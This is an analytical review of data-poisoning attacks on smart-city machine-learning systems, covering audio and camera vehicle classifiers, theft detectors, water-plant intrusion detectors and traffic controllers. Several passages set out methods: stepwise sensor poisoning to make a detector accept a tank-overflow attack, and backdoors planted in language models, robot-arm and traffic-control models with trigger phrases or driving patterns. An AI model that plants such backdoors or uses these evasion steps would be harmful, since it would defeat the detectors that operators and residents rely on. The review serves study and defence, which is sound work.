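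Rare trucks can be hard to recognise in pictures too. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small network trained on 90 photographs of trucks and 400 each of cars, cats and dogs. With no false labels in its training data, it recognised only 13 of 150 test trucks and classified 103 of them as cars. By Dahme's measure, that is an attack success rate of 69%, although there was no attack. The network was poor overall, with an accuracy of 50.3%, so the figure doesn't apply to the Melbourne recordings. But it shows that an attack success rate means little without a reliable measurement of how often the unaltered model makes the same mistake.

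The last row of the table has a separate problem. Dahme reports changing 192 truck labels at the 2% rate, but states that the training set had only about 182 truck clips. The program may have picked some clips twice, or one of the numbers may be wrong. If the program relabelled every truck clip, the network had no examples of trucks to learn from, which would explain why it classified nearly all trucks as cars.

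More surprisingly, changing 48 labels had the same effect. The network still had about 134 correctly labelled trucks in that test, but it did no better than when it apparently had none. Either the 48 false labels cancelled out the 134 true ones, or the network had never learned much from the true ones.

A confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, would probably settle the question. Dahme recommends that operators use one to detect this kind of attack but doesn't publish one for the unaltered network.

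A model can misclassify every example of a rare class with little effect on its overall accuracy, if the attack doesn't affect the other classes. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on Dahme's experiment. In that experiment, networks trained on the altered labels classified almost all the test trucks as cars, but it doesn't establish how much of this was due to the 48 false labels.

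### Share of the dataset or share of the class

The 48 labels are 0.5% of all the clips but 26% of the truck clips used for training. The 26% figure better indicates how much the attacker changed what the network could learn about trucks. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of truck clips partly explains the high success rate.

Theory suggests that even 26% should not be enough if trucks sound clearly different from cars. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives a formula for an ideal classifier when false labels depend on the true class. If all the false labels are for the same other class, the classifier starts to get the true class wrong when more than half of its labels are false. With 26% of the labels changed, 74% of the clips that sound like trucks are still labeled "truck", so "truck" remains the best answer.

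False labels spread evenly over all the classes do even less harm. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), a network with unlimited training data can tolerate them until they make up (K − 1)/K of all labels, where K is the number of classes. With six classes, that is 83%. Below that share, the true label is more common than each of the five false ones. An attacker who uses the same false class every time therefore needs far fewer false labels.

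An attacker can change a model's answer by altering fewer labels when the classes overlap. Imagine a low rumble that occurs in 20 truck clips and 12 car clips. With true labels, "truck" is the better answer by 20 to 12. If the attacker changes five of the truck labels to "car", then "car" becomes the better answer by 17 to 15. The altered model gets all 20 trucks wrong but all 12 cars right, so it loses only 8 correct answers overall.

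Overlap of this kind could explain part of the Melbourne result. But for 26% to be enough, trucks would have to make up between 50% and 68% of the clips with a given sound, and this would have to hold for nearly every truck in the dataset, which seems unlikely. However, a real network trained on 182 trucks is far from ideal and might change its answers with fewer altered records.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) measures the poisoning rate, α, relative to the number of records in the targeted group. For a group of 200, α = 0.5 means the attacker adds 100 false records. The paper's attacker can add records but not change existing ones, and doesn't know exactly what is in the training set but has similar data to practise on. Such an attacker is more like a resident who uploads pictures than someone who can edit the label file.

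They report two results for each attack. Target damage is the increase in errors on the chosen group, and collateral damage is the increase in errors on everything else. Dahme's accuracy limit is exact only when the collateral damage is zero.

In one test, Jagielski and colleagues used 126 false records to bring the error rate to 74% on one group in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The training set had 25,000 pictures, so the overall poisoning rate was about 0.5%, as small as Dahme's. But here the attacker added records, and the researchers compared the result with a model trained on clean data.

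The largest increases in error come from the most vulnerable groups. In a test on photographs of faces, Jagielski and colleagues added as many false records as the targeted group had true ones. Errors rose by 40 percentage points in the worst-hit group but by an average of 8.6 points across the ten worst-hit groups. On US census records, the figures were 46.7 and 14.8 points. A later study of the same census data, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), used stronger attacks and found that groups still differed widely in vulnerability. An attacker who targets a particular street or type of vehicle may therefore face a harder task than one who is free to choose any group.

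The choice of records also matters. Dahme relabelled trucks at random, but Zhao and colleagues describe a study in which an attacker used clustering to find the most influential records. Changing the labels on those records did far more damage than changing labels at random. An attacker may therefore need fewer than Dahme's 48 labels, even setting aside the doubts about the baseline.

Trucks can be even rarer in a city's training data than they were in Melbourne. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for street cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Only 86 of its 16,581 training images, or 0.5%, show commercial trucks. Changing the labels on 26% of those truck images would affect about 22 images, or 0.13% of the dataset. If trucks were equally rare in the test data, misclassifying every truck would lower overall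 accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

An engineer who checked the accuracy for trucks separately would still learn little, because each of the two test sets contained only ten commercial trucks. One extra mistake would lower the measured accuracy on that set by ten percentage points. Of the 86 trucks in the training images, 84 came from the web and only two from the street footage. Someone who wanted to poison this class would therefore have had more opportunity through web images than through the cameras.

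### Backdoors compared with label flipping

Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a white square, 12 pixels by 12, to the bottom-right corner of each relabelled truck clip's spectrogram. The network was meant to classify trucks as cars only when the square was present. Instead, it classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the square, which fits 37 of the 39 test clips in each case.

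Dahme concludes that when a class is rare, a backdoor turns into ordinary label flipping. The false labels remove so many truck examples that the network can no longer recognise any trucks, with or without the square. This is plausible, but if the unaltered network could hardly recognise trucks, a backdoor had no correct behaviour to leave intact. The test also covered only one class and one poisoning rate. An attacker could try adding marked copies of truck clips while leaving the original labels alone, which would preserve the true examples.

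As Jagielski and colleagues point out, label flipping affects ordinary examples of the targeted group, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anything once the model is in use. Every truck benefits, even if its driver knows nothing about the attack. A backdoor, by contrast, helps only a vehicle that carries the trigger. In Melbourne, the attacker would have to get the equivalent of the white square into a live recording. Dahme added the square to the spectrograms by computer and did not test it with a sound played at an intersection.

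Label flipping is easier to find than a backdoor because the model fails on ordinary trucks. Measuring accuracy on trucks separately would expose it, provided the test set has enough trucks and the attacker hasn't changed the test labels too. The same check would miss a working backdoor. Dahme proposes hashing and signing the training files to catch both kinds of change.

The number of false records needed to plant a backdoor in a model may not grow with the amount of training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each false document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, and a poisoned model produced gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase. The attack failed with 100 false documents but worked with 250 on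 every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

A likely reason is that the trigger phrase doesn't occur in the clean data, so more clean documents don't contradict what the model has learned about it. Label flipping is different, because every correctly labelled truck counts against the false labels. If Melbourne had recorded ten times as many trucks, the 48 changed labels would have been 2.6% of the truck training clips and would probably have done little. Extra clean data might not dilute a rare trigger in this way, but the figure of 250 documents applies to language models, and the number for a network that classifies sounds or pictures could be quite different.

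When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned model on clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened. A city would get this benefit only if its engineers kept training the existing model on new, clean records. If they trained a new model from scratch on data that still included the poisoned records, they could reintroduce the backdoor.

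## Experiments on electricity, water, traffic control and shared sensing

The lane-change and truck-sound experiments altered stored records directly. An attacker might instead control a meter, a sensor or a vehicle, and wait for an engineer to add its readings to a training set. Researchers have tested both approaches on electricity, water and traffic systems, using recorded data and simulations.

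### Electricity meters that mislead a theft detector

Electricity theft detectors learn partly from the meter readings of customers whom the utility believes to be honest. *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, by Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, examines what happens when some of those customers are thieves. A customer who hacks a smart meter can make it report less electricity than the home uses. If the utility doesn't find out, it will train the next detector on these readings as examples of honest use. The thief doesn't need access to the utility's database or knowledge of its model, because the utility itself labels the false readings as honest.

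The team used half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months. They treated these readings as honest and created thefts by altering them in six ways. One method multiplies every reading by the same fraction, another reports zero for part of the day, and a third reverses the order of the day's readings so that heavy use appears when electricity is cheap. The team then poisoned the training data by relabelling some of the thefts as honest. They tested seven detectors with false labels for 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of customers.

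The best detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Engineers train it only on readings assumed to be from honest customers, so a large reconstruction error suggests theft. The weakest detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer.

| Customers with false labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
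| Autoencoder: thefts detected | 94.1% | 90.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| Autoencoder: false alarms | 5.2% | 9.2% | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Random forest: thefts detected | 82.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 66.8% |
| Random forest: false alarms | 17.6% | 20.3% | 26.4% | 33.3% |

Suppose 100 of a utility's 10,000 customers steal, and the utility judges every customer on one day's readings. With clean training data, the autoencoder would flag 94 of the thieves and about 515 honest customers. At the highest poisoning rate, it would flag 81 thieves and about 1,820 honest customers, so inspectors would spend far more time on false alarms.

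False alarms rose for all seven detectors, which is surprising because a detector that has learned to treat some thefts as honest use should flag fewer people. The way the team chose the autoencoder's threshold might explain the autoencoder's increase, but they chose thresholds this way for only two of the detectors.

The poisoning rates may also be too high. Takiddin and colleagues justify them by pointing out that even a detector with clean training data misses 6% to 20% of thefts, but that is a share of thieves rather than of all customers. If 2% of customers steal and the detector misses a fifth of them, only 0.4% of customers have false labels. A poisoning rate of 10% is far above what undetected theft would normally produce for a model that trains only on supposedly honest readings.

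The team also trained a separate detector for each customer. When they poisoned 30% of each customer's data, the detection rate fell by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for the shared detectors. The difference is small, but the experiment did not test the worst case for a separate detector, in which a customer steals from the day the meter is installed and so could supply all of the detector's training data.

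Most thieves only want a lower bill, so they contaminate the detector's training data by accident. A thief who knew about the detector could contaminate the data deliberately by lowering the reported use by 1% each week. After a year, the meter would report 59% of actual use, without the sudden drop that theft detectors are designed to catch.

### Demand forecasts and power output

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests electricity demand forecasts from a model fitted to altered records. The model is Tao's vanilla benchmark, a standard linear regression. The attacker picks k% of the past demand values at random and raises each by p%. The fitted model then overestimates demand, which wastes money on unnecessary generation. Lowering the values instead could leave the operator short of power and contribute to a blackout.

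A simple calculation gives the approximate size of the error. If the attacker raises 20% of the values by 30%, the average recorded demand rises by

20% × 30% = 6%

Because the attacker picks the hours at random, an ordinary regression with plenty of data would raise its forecasts by about the same amount, so a forecast of 10,000 megawatts would become 10,600. Operators would probably notice quickly, since every forecast would be too high. An attacker who altered only the records for the hottest evenings could leave the forecasts for ordinary days accurate. Either attack requires access to the utility's stored data, which a customer with one hacked meter doesn't have.

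Other models go a step further and recommend how much power each station should produce. Finding the cheapest safe settings can take a lot of computing time, so researchers train neural networks to imitate the calculation. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) describes an attack on the demand data that trains these networks. The attacker solves

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

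where x is the true demand data, δ is the attacker's change, y is the correct power output, θ is the network's learned numbers and L is its error. A limit on δ keeps the altered data plausible. The attack aims for settings that cost more than necessary or that break a physical limit, such as the capacity of a power line. An operator can check the physical limits with a fixed rule before using a setting, but a safe setting that costs slightly too much would be harder to notice.

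The formula holds θ fixed while the attacker chooses δ, which requires less computation but might miss the most damaging changes. The lane-change attack was more thorough because its program calculated how the model would change after refitting.

Attackers can also poison data that doesn't come from the grid. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes an attack on the environmental data that a model uses to predict a power plant's output. The review also covers experiments in which poisoned meter data misled theft detectors in smart neighbourhoods.

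### Gradual changes at a water plant

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could teach a water plant's intrusion detector to ignore a planned attack. The attacker controls one sensor and can't reach the rest of the plant's network. The plant's controller and the detector both receive the sensor's false readings.

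The detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs recent readings from several sensors, pumps and valves. It raises an alert if its error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row. Operators retrain the detector on recent data, leaving out anything that caused an alert. The attacker therefore has to approach the final false value in small steps.

Suppose a simpler detector expects a tank's water level to be 600 mm and raises an alert if the reported level differs by more than 50 mm. An attacker wants to report 300 mm, so that the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. The attacker starts by reporting 560 mm, which causes no alert. If retraining moves the expected level halfway to this reading, the detector now expects 580 mm and accepts 540 mm. Each time the attacker reports a level 40 mm below the expected one, retraining lowers the expected level by another 20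 mm. After 13 retrainings it is 340 mm, and the detector accepts a reading of 300 mm.

By then, this simple detector would raise an alert at the true level of 600 mm, but a neural network can learn to accept both levels. Kravchik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the detector missed it and still raised no false alarms on normal data.

They tried two ways of choosing the steps. The first, interpolation, moves the readings halfway towards the planned attack. If the detector raises no alert, the program adds the readings to the training data, retrains the detector and takes another step. If the detector raises an alert, the program tries a smaller step. The second method works backwards through the training process to calculate how each reading affects the detector. Both methods assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when operators retrain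 it.

The data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks, with readings every second. The team selected seven attacks that falsify the water level in a tank, causing it to overflow or run dry. They didn't know the true water levels during these attacks, so they recreated the attacks by altering normal data.

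The team tested each attack on four versions of the detector, which examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 tests and the second method in 20. Detectors that examined longer sequences were usually harder to poison. For one attack that would overflow a tank, interpolation needed one poisoned sample for the 2-reading version and 32 for the 30-reading version. Each sample is a whole sequence of readings, so these numbers are not poisoning rates. In separate tests on artificial signals, many attacks needed poisoned data several times the size of the original training set.

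The detector's threshold also affected whether attacks succeeded. The team usually set it at 0.2, on a scale where normal readings range from −0.5 to 0.5, and many attacks failed when they lowered it to 0.1. They found that it could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so many of their tests used a detector that was easier to fool than necessary.

Earlier in 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai had reached the opposite conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog*, finding that an autoencoder trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning in all ten attacks they tried. Differences in set-up could explain the conflicting results, since the threshold and sequence length have such a large effect.

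### When the attacker knows less

In *Practical Evaluation of ICS Attack Detectors Poisoning*, Kravchik et al. extended this work to two more water datasets, BATADAL and WADI. The attacks succeeded in seven of eight settings on each. The team then used artificial signals to test attacks based on a wrong assumption about the detector.

They first changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers during training. In the published table, the attack worked against the expected optimiser in 16 of 30 settings. Of those 16, 13 also worked against one alternative optimiser and nine against another. The paper gives lower success rates, 40% and 28%, apparently because it counts each of the 16 attacks twice in the total.

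An attacker who was wrong about the type of network did much worse. Data designed to poison an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 settings. The poisoning reduced the convolutional network's error during the planned attack, but not enough to hide it. A plant that keeps its detector's design secret might therefore be much harder to attack, although the tests used artificial signals.

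Recorded data can't show how a plant would react to the false readings used for poisoning, so Kravchik et al. used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. In one attack, a sensor's false readings overstate a flow for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve in response, and liquid builds up behind it. When the false readings stop, the valve opens and liquid rushes into the next vessel, which triggers a safety shutdown.

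Without poisoning, the detector raised 349 alerts during this attack. After five poisoned samples, it raised 71, all of them just before the shutdown, too late to help the operators. In the other three simulated attacks, poisoning removed every alert, although the plant still shut down.

These results required a lot of preparation. The false readings used for poisoning could shut down the plant too early, so the team trained one model to predict how the plant would react and another to predict whether it would shut down. For one attack, the second model used data from more than 19,000 simulated cases. An attacker without an accurate simulator of the target plant couldn't prepare this way.

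### Old attacks mixed into normal data

An attacker who can reach a plant's archive could add records of old attacks to the data that engineers believe to be normal. An employee could do the same accidentally by exporting the wrong dates. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 detectors, again with SWaT data. They added attack records equal to between 1% and 10% of the number of normal records. The attacker knows the detector's general method and the types of data it uses, but doesn't need its learned parameters.

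Ozbek and colleagues measured the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls if the detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder that examined 30 readings at a time, scored 0.881. When the team added 1% of randomly chosen attack records, its score fell to 0.440, and the score of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to 0.335. But an isolation forest, which separates unusual records with random splits, started at 0.733 and its score did not fall even at 10%.

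The way the two detectors work may explain this result. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new reading to the fifth-closest training record. It trained on 50,000 randomly selected records, about 500 of which would be attack records at the 1% rate. That is roughly one for every two minutes of attack in the SWaT data, so a ten-minute attack would supply about five. A new reading from the same attack could then have five close matches and look normal. Each tree in the isolation forest uses only 256 records, so it would contain two or three attack records, too few to represent any one attack well.

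This was also an unusually favourable test for the attacker. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so one second of an attack could be in the training set and the next in the test set. The results show that a detector can learn to accept attacks that are in its training data, but not that it would miss a new kind of attack.

The isolation forest's resistance to poisoning is also of limited value to a plant, because the model missed 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data.

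Ozbek and colleagues also added small random errors to normal records, which had little effect. The errors pushed the readings in no consistent direction, whereas Kravchik and colleagues moved theirs steadily towards one planned attack.

### Backdoors in traffic controllers

A controller trained by reinforcement learning receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximise the total,

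R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after that, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that usually gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as the next one.

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a controller of this kind. The controller drives one automated car on a circular road in a traffic simulator. Human drivers on such a road tend to create waves of stopping and starting, even without an accident. One car can smooth out these waves by speeding up and slowing down at the right moments, and the controller is rewarded for doing so.

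The attacker retrains the controller on a mixture of genuine and malicious examples. The malicious examples pair a trigger, which is a particular combination of car speeds and positions, with harmful braking or acceleration. The team chose combinations that were physically possible and close to normal traffic so they would not stand out in the training data. A driver can partly control the trigger by moving to the right position at the right speed.

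In one version of the attack, the trigger makes the car bring back the stop-and-go waves. In the other, it makes the car accelerate into the vehicle in front, perhaps so that someone can claim insurance. Without the trigger, the controller's total reward fell by at most 1%, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

This experiment measured simulated jams and crashes, but it gave the attacker control over retraining, which a supplier might have but a driver would not. It also used a single automated car on a circuit, which is much simpler than a city's road network.

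*Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes a backdoor in a learned signal controller, which normally tries to reduce the waiting time of all the vehicles around a junction. An unusual way of driving triggers the backdoor, and the controller then ignores some of that waiting time. The attacker could do this from an ordinary car, without touching the signal equipment. At a junction with a conflict monitor, the likely harm is delay.

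### Sensing systems that learn whom to trust

Some shared-sensing systems estimate the true value of something, such as pollution on a street, and the reliability of each contributor at the same time. This is called truth discovery. The program starts with equal weights for all contributors and repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each value as the weighted average of the reports.
2. Give each contributor a weight of 1 divided by the average squared difference between their reports and the estimates.

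The system learns the weights from the contributors' reports, which are its training data. An attacker can exploit this by reporting accurately almost everywhere and lying in one place.

Suppose five phones report pollution on 20 streets. Three belong to honest residents and have cheap sensors, with an average squared error of 4, so each has a weight of 0.25. The other two are Sybil devices. Their owner uses a better sensor on 19 of the streets, where their average squared error is 1, so each has a weight of 1. On the last street the true level is 40, but both fake phones report 20. If the honest phones report 40, the estimate is

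(3 × 0.25 × 40 + 2 × 1 × 20) / (3 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) = 25.5

A plain average would be 32, so the weights have made the error worse. In the next update, the program treats the honest phones as unreliable and lowers their weights, because the estimate is closer to the false reports. If nothing changes on the other streets, the estimate eventually settles at about 21. The honest phones would also have less influence on the estimate from the next set of reports.

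Only two of the 100 reports are false, a poisoning rate of 2%. But the attack depends on there being few honest phones on the street. With 30 honest phones, the first estimate would be 35.8. This is an invented calculation, not an experiment, and a real system might limit how much weight any contributor can gain.

### Damaged 3D scans

Driverless cars and some roadside sensors use lidar, which measures distances with a laser and represents an object as a cloud of points. Lidar datasets are often small, so developers may enlarge them with artificial examples. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding these examples dilutes poisoned data or makes it more harmful.

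The team trained a classifier to distinguish two classes of computer-drawn objects, using 1,500 training files for each. To poison one class, they randomly deleted half of the points in up to 40% of its files. The attack left the labels correct and required no knowledge of the classifier. In a second test, they used the poisoned files to train a generative network, which produced artificial examples of that class to train the classifier. Both tests used training sets of the same size.

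| Poisoning rate in the targeted class | Attack success, original files | Attack success, artificial files |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Lazrag and colleagues define attack success as the increase in missed objects divided by the number of test files. The test set had 600 files, but only 300 showed the targeted class. The other accuracy figures in the paper are consistent with dividing by all 600. The success rates at 40% poisoning are therefore about 12% and 35% of the targeted objects, twice the published figures.

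The artificial files probably did more harm because the generative network learned from intact and damaged files together, so the damage could affect any object it produced. With the original files, at least 60% of the targeted class was always intact.

Lazrag and colleagues also estimated how this would affect a driverless car. They put the attack success rates into a diagram of how the car's sensors, software and decisions depend on one another. At 40% poisoning, the estimated impact on the car's decision-making was 4% with the original files and 13% with the artificial ones. The team set some of the diagram's probabilities by hand and did not test the poisoned classifier in a real or simulated car. The accuracy results are therefore much better evidence than the driving estimates.

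### How realistic are the experiments?

| Experiment | Data or system | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Result | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takiddin and colleagues | Irish meter readings with simulated thefts | Labels for 10–30% of customers | Nothing about the detector | Best detector's detection rate falls from 94.1% to 80.8% | Not measured |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Recordings from a small water plant | One sensor's readings, gradually | Everything | Interpolation succeeds in 25 of 28 tests | Not measured |
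| Kravchik et al., plant simulation | Simulated chemical plant | One sensor's readings, in 4 to 11 samples | Everything | Few or no alerts in four attacks | Simulated shutdown |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Recordings from the same water plant | Adds 1–10% attack records, or adds noise to normal ones | The general method | From no loss to a collapse at 1% | Not measured |
| Wang, Sarkar and colleagues | Simulated circular road | Examples used to retrain the controller | Enough to retrain the controller | At most 1% less reward without the trigger | Simulated jams and crashes |
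| Lazrag and colleagues | Computer-drawn objects | Points in up to 40% of one class | Nothing about the classifier | 5.8% attack success, or 17.6% with artificial files | Estimated, not measured |

None of these six experiments used a live city system. Two assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and *Stop-and-Go* let the attacker retrain the controller. Only two measured harm to a service as well as model error. Both were simulations in which the attacker had full knowledge or controlled retraining.

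The attackers who knew nothing about the model mostly needed a lot of false data, at least 10% of customers in the electricity experiment and up to 40% of a class in the lidar one. The attacker in Ozbek and colleagues' experiment needed only 1%, but had to get real attack records into the plant's archive.

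## Why attackers might target city training data, and why they might not

In their 2023 guidance, CISA and six other agencies call smart cities attractive targets because they hold large amounts of sensitive data about governments, businesses and residents, and because some combine that data using complex AI software that may have weaknesses. But thieves and spies can copy sensitive data without changing any model, and an intruder could exploit weak software in many ways besides poisoning its training data. The guidance doesn't mention training data, so although it shows that cities have something worth attacking, it doesn't show that an attacker would choose data poisoning.

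Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley asked 76 cybersecurity experts to compare nine city technologies by technical vulnerability, attractiveness to nation-state attackers and the potential impact of an attack, according to Route Fifty's *The riskiest smart city technologies* (2021). The experts rated emergency alerts, street video surveillance and smart traffic signals as the riskiest. Wray (2021) reported in *Cyber experts rank riskiest smart city systems* that smart bins and satellite leak detection were among the least risky.

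An emergency alert system doesn't need a learned model, and an intruder can simply send a false alert. The system's high ranking suggests that the experts were thinking about cyberattacks in general. Their answers, given in 2020, were also judgments about what could happen rather than a count of past events.

### Six premises

The argument that city training data is an attractive target depends on six premises:

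1. People outside the city can add to the training data or alter it.
2. A small amount of false data is enough.
3. The effect continues after the attacker loses access to the source.
4. Ordinary checks don't reveal it.
5. Cities and vendors are badly placed to notice, and one vendor's model may serve many cities.
6. The altered model gives the attacker something of physical, financial or political value.

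The argument works only if all six premises are true of the same service. San José's bus-priority model retrains every week and acts without anyone's approval, but its data comes from the city's own buses, so a stranger would struggle to add to it. New York's fire-risk model uses complaints that anyone can make, but a landlord who wants fewer inspections gains nothing by filing complaints about their own building.

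### Who can reach the data

Most companies keep their training data closed to outsiders. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said no third party could access their training data, and 6.6% said it was open to the public.

A closed database can still contain public data. Among respondents with closed training data, 47% used no public data, but at least 42% used some. For 10%, public data made up more than three-quarters of the total. An attacker could alter that data at its source without breaking into the company.

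The largest groups of respondents worked in healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry, so these percentages may not apply to city services. The question about access could also miss the attack route that matters most for cities. An engineer at a navigation company could truthfully answer that no outsider has access to the training data, even though every driver who uses the app adds to it.

Outsiders can contribute training data to services that learn from phones, home meters or complaints. They have less influence over a model that learns from roadside cameras, because although anyone can drive past a camera, the vendor's workers choose the labels.

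### Whether honest data dilutes false data

Researchers often assume that an attacker can supply more false data than an outsider could. Grosse and colleagues compared their survey with an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers. In 13 of the papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30%. Fewer than 11% of the survey's respondents got between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources.

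Two studies that tried to be more realistic seem to disagree about how well honest data protects a model. The first, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), tested attacks on federated learning under the conditions that large companies face. The team, which included Google researchers, argued that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of the devices, whereas earlier studies of this kind of attack had assumed control of 20% to 50%. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%.

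When labels were flipped on 0.1% of the devices and the server averaged all updates without any defence, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters, from 86.6% to 85.1% on small photographs, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. Attackers who broke into only 0.01% of the devices and changed the model updates directly did more damage, reducing accuracy on handwritten characters to 73.4%. But with simple defences, such as a cap on the size of each update, most losses stayed below one percentage point even when the attacker controlled 1% of the devices.

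Souly and colleagues found that honest data gave much less protection, since 250 false documents were enough to poison language models of every size they tested. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. They argue that poisoning becomes easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to insert the same few documents.

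The results of these studies can both be true because the attackers had different goals. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, so every honest record counteracted them. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, which honest text does little to counteract.

Much city data should behave more like the data in the federated learning study, because accurate records of a street's traffic or of electricity use contradict false ones. But the protection depends on how much accurate data there is about the same street or the same kind of customer, not on the size of the whole dataset. Suppose a navigation service records a million trips a week in a city, of which 40 use Elm Street. Someone who adds 40 fake trips there has contributed 0.004% of the city's data but half of the street's.

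The low percentages that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic are also much cheaper to reach in a small project. At the team's estimate of about $25 per phone, 0.1% of a billion phones (a million phones) would cost $25 million, while 0.1% of the phones in a city app with 20,000 users (20 phones) would cost $500. The team also assumed that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, which Waze failed to do in the 2016 experiments. They did not test attacks on a single class or place, which are probably more useful to someone with a local motive.

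One study concluded, from a test with 50 participants, that poisoned data has no effect on a model that up to 100 organisations train together. This result is more reassuring for 50 cities that share a model than for two. One participant can also supply most of the data, as Munich did in the German heat-image study, with 88% of the pictures.

The language-model result applies most directly to chat assistants like New York's former MyCity chatbot. The city could do little to keep the false documents out, because they would enter the model developer's training data. The backdoor would also have to survive the developer's later safety training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would.

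It is less clear whether a fixed number of false records would be enough for a model that uses cameras or other sensors. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, planted a backdoor in the model that controls a small robot arm by adding three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones. The arm uses two cameras and a written instruction to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a square. After the poisoning, it failed every time the instruction contained the trigger word, but still succeeded about half the time without it, as it had before the poisoning. The trigger word also reduced the clean model's success rate, to about 28%.

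Three recordings are about 1% of that training set. Bühler and Schutera used only one amount of clean data, so their experiment can't show whether an attacker needs three recordings or 1% of the total, and they leave the question open. In a shared robotics collection they describe, which has 22,900 recordings, an attacker might need three or about 230. Their trigger was a written word, whereas a city camera would have to recognise something painted on a vehicle, in changing light and from different angles.

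### Lasting errors that nobody sees

A poisoned model can keep making the error the attacker intended after a technician has repaired the sensor or a company has closed the fake accounts. In a model like New York's fire-risk score, a false record can stay in use for five years. Shejwalkar and colleagues note, however, that in federated learning the effect of poisoning the data once, before training starts, may fade quickly.

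The lasting effect of poisoned training data isn't useful to every attacker. A protester who wants to block traffic during a summit has no use for a bad forecast the following year. An extortionist has to offer to undo the damage, but if the city knows roughly when the false data arrived, it can leave out that period and retrain the model without paying.

Ordinary checks can miss poisoning because overall accuracy hides errors on a rare class. Operators may also have no clean model for comparison. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a company whose poisoned model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that a clean one would have reached 85%. Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that poisoned demand forecasts for power grids look like ordinary model drift, so operators may take a long time to suspect an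 attack.

People often notice the effects of an attack even when the model's accuracy figures look normal. If false data shifts traffic from one road to another, drivers sit in queues and residents of the second road complain. An engineer can then change the signal timing without knowing why the model went wrong.

An attack is much easier to hide when it is meant to make the model miss something, because people rarely complain about an alert that never came, a meter that no inspector visited or a tanker that a camera didn't count. Poisoning is therefore most attractive to someone who wants to avoid attention.

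### Vendors that serve many cities

Cities often can't see how a vendor's system works. CISA warns that as cities connect more systems, their staff may lose track of the overall risk, including the risk from equipment that vendors own and operate. It also warns that a smart-city vendor can pose a much higher risk than a supplier in other industries, because basic services depend on one another.

Someone who poisoned a vendor's model could affect all of the vendor's customers at once. SoundThinking, for example, has more than 170 customers for ShotSpotter. A vendor's product might also inherit a backdoor from a model made by someone else. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48% of respondents fine-tuned a third party's model.

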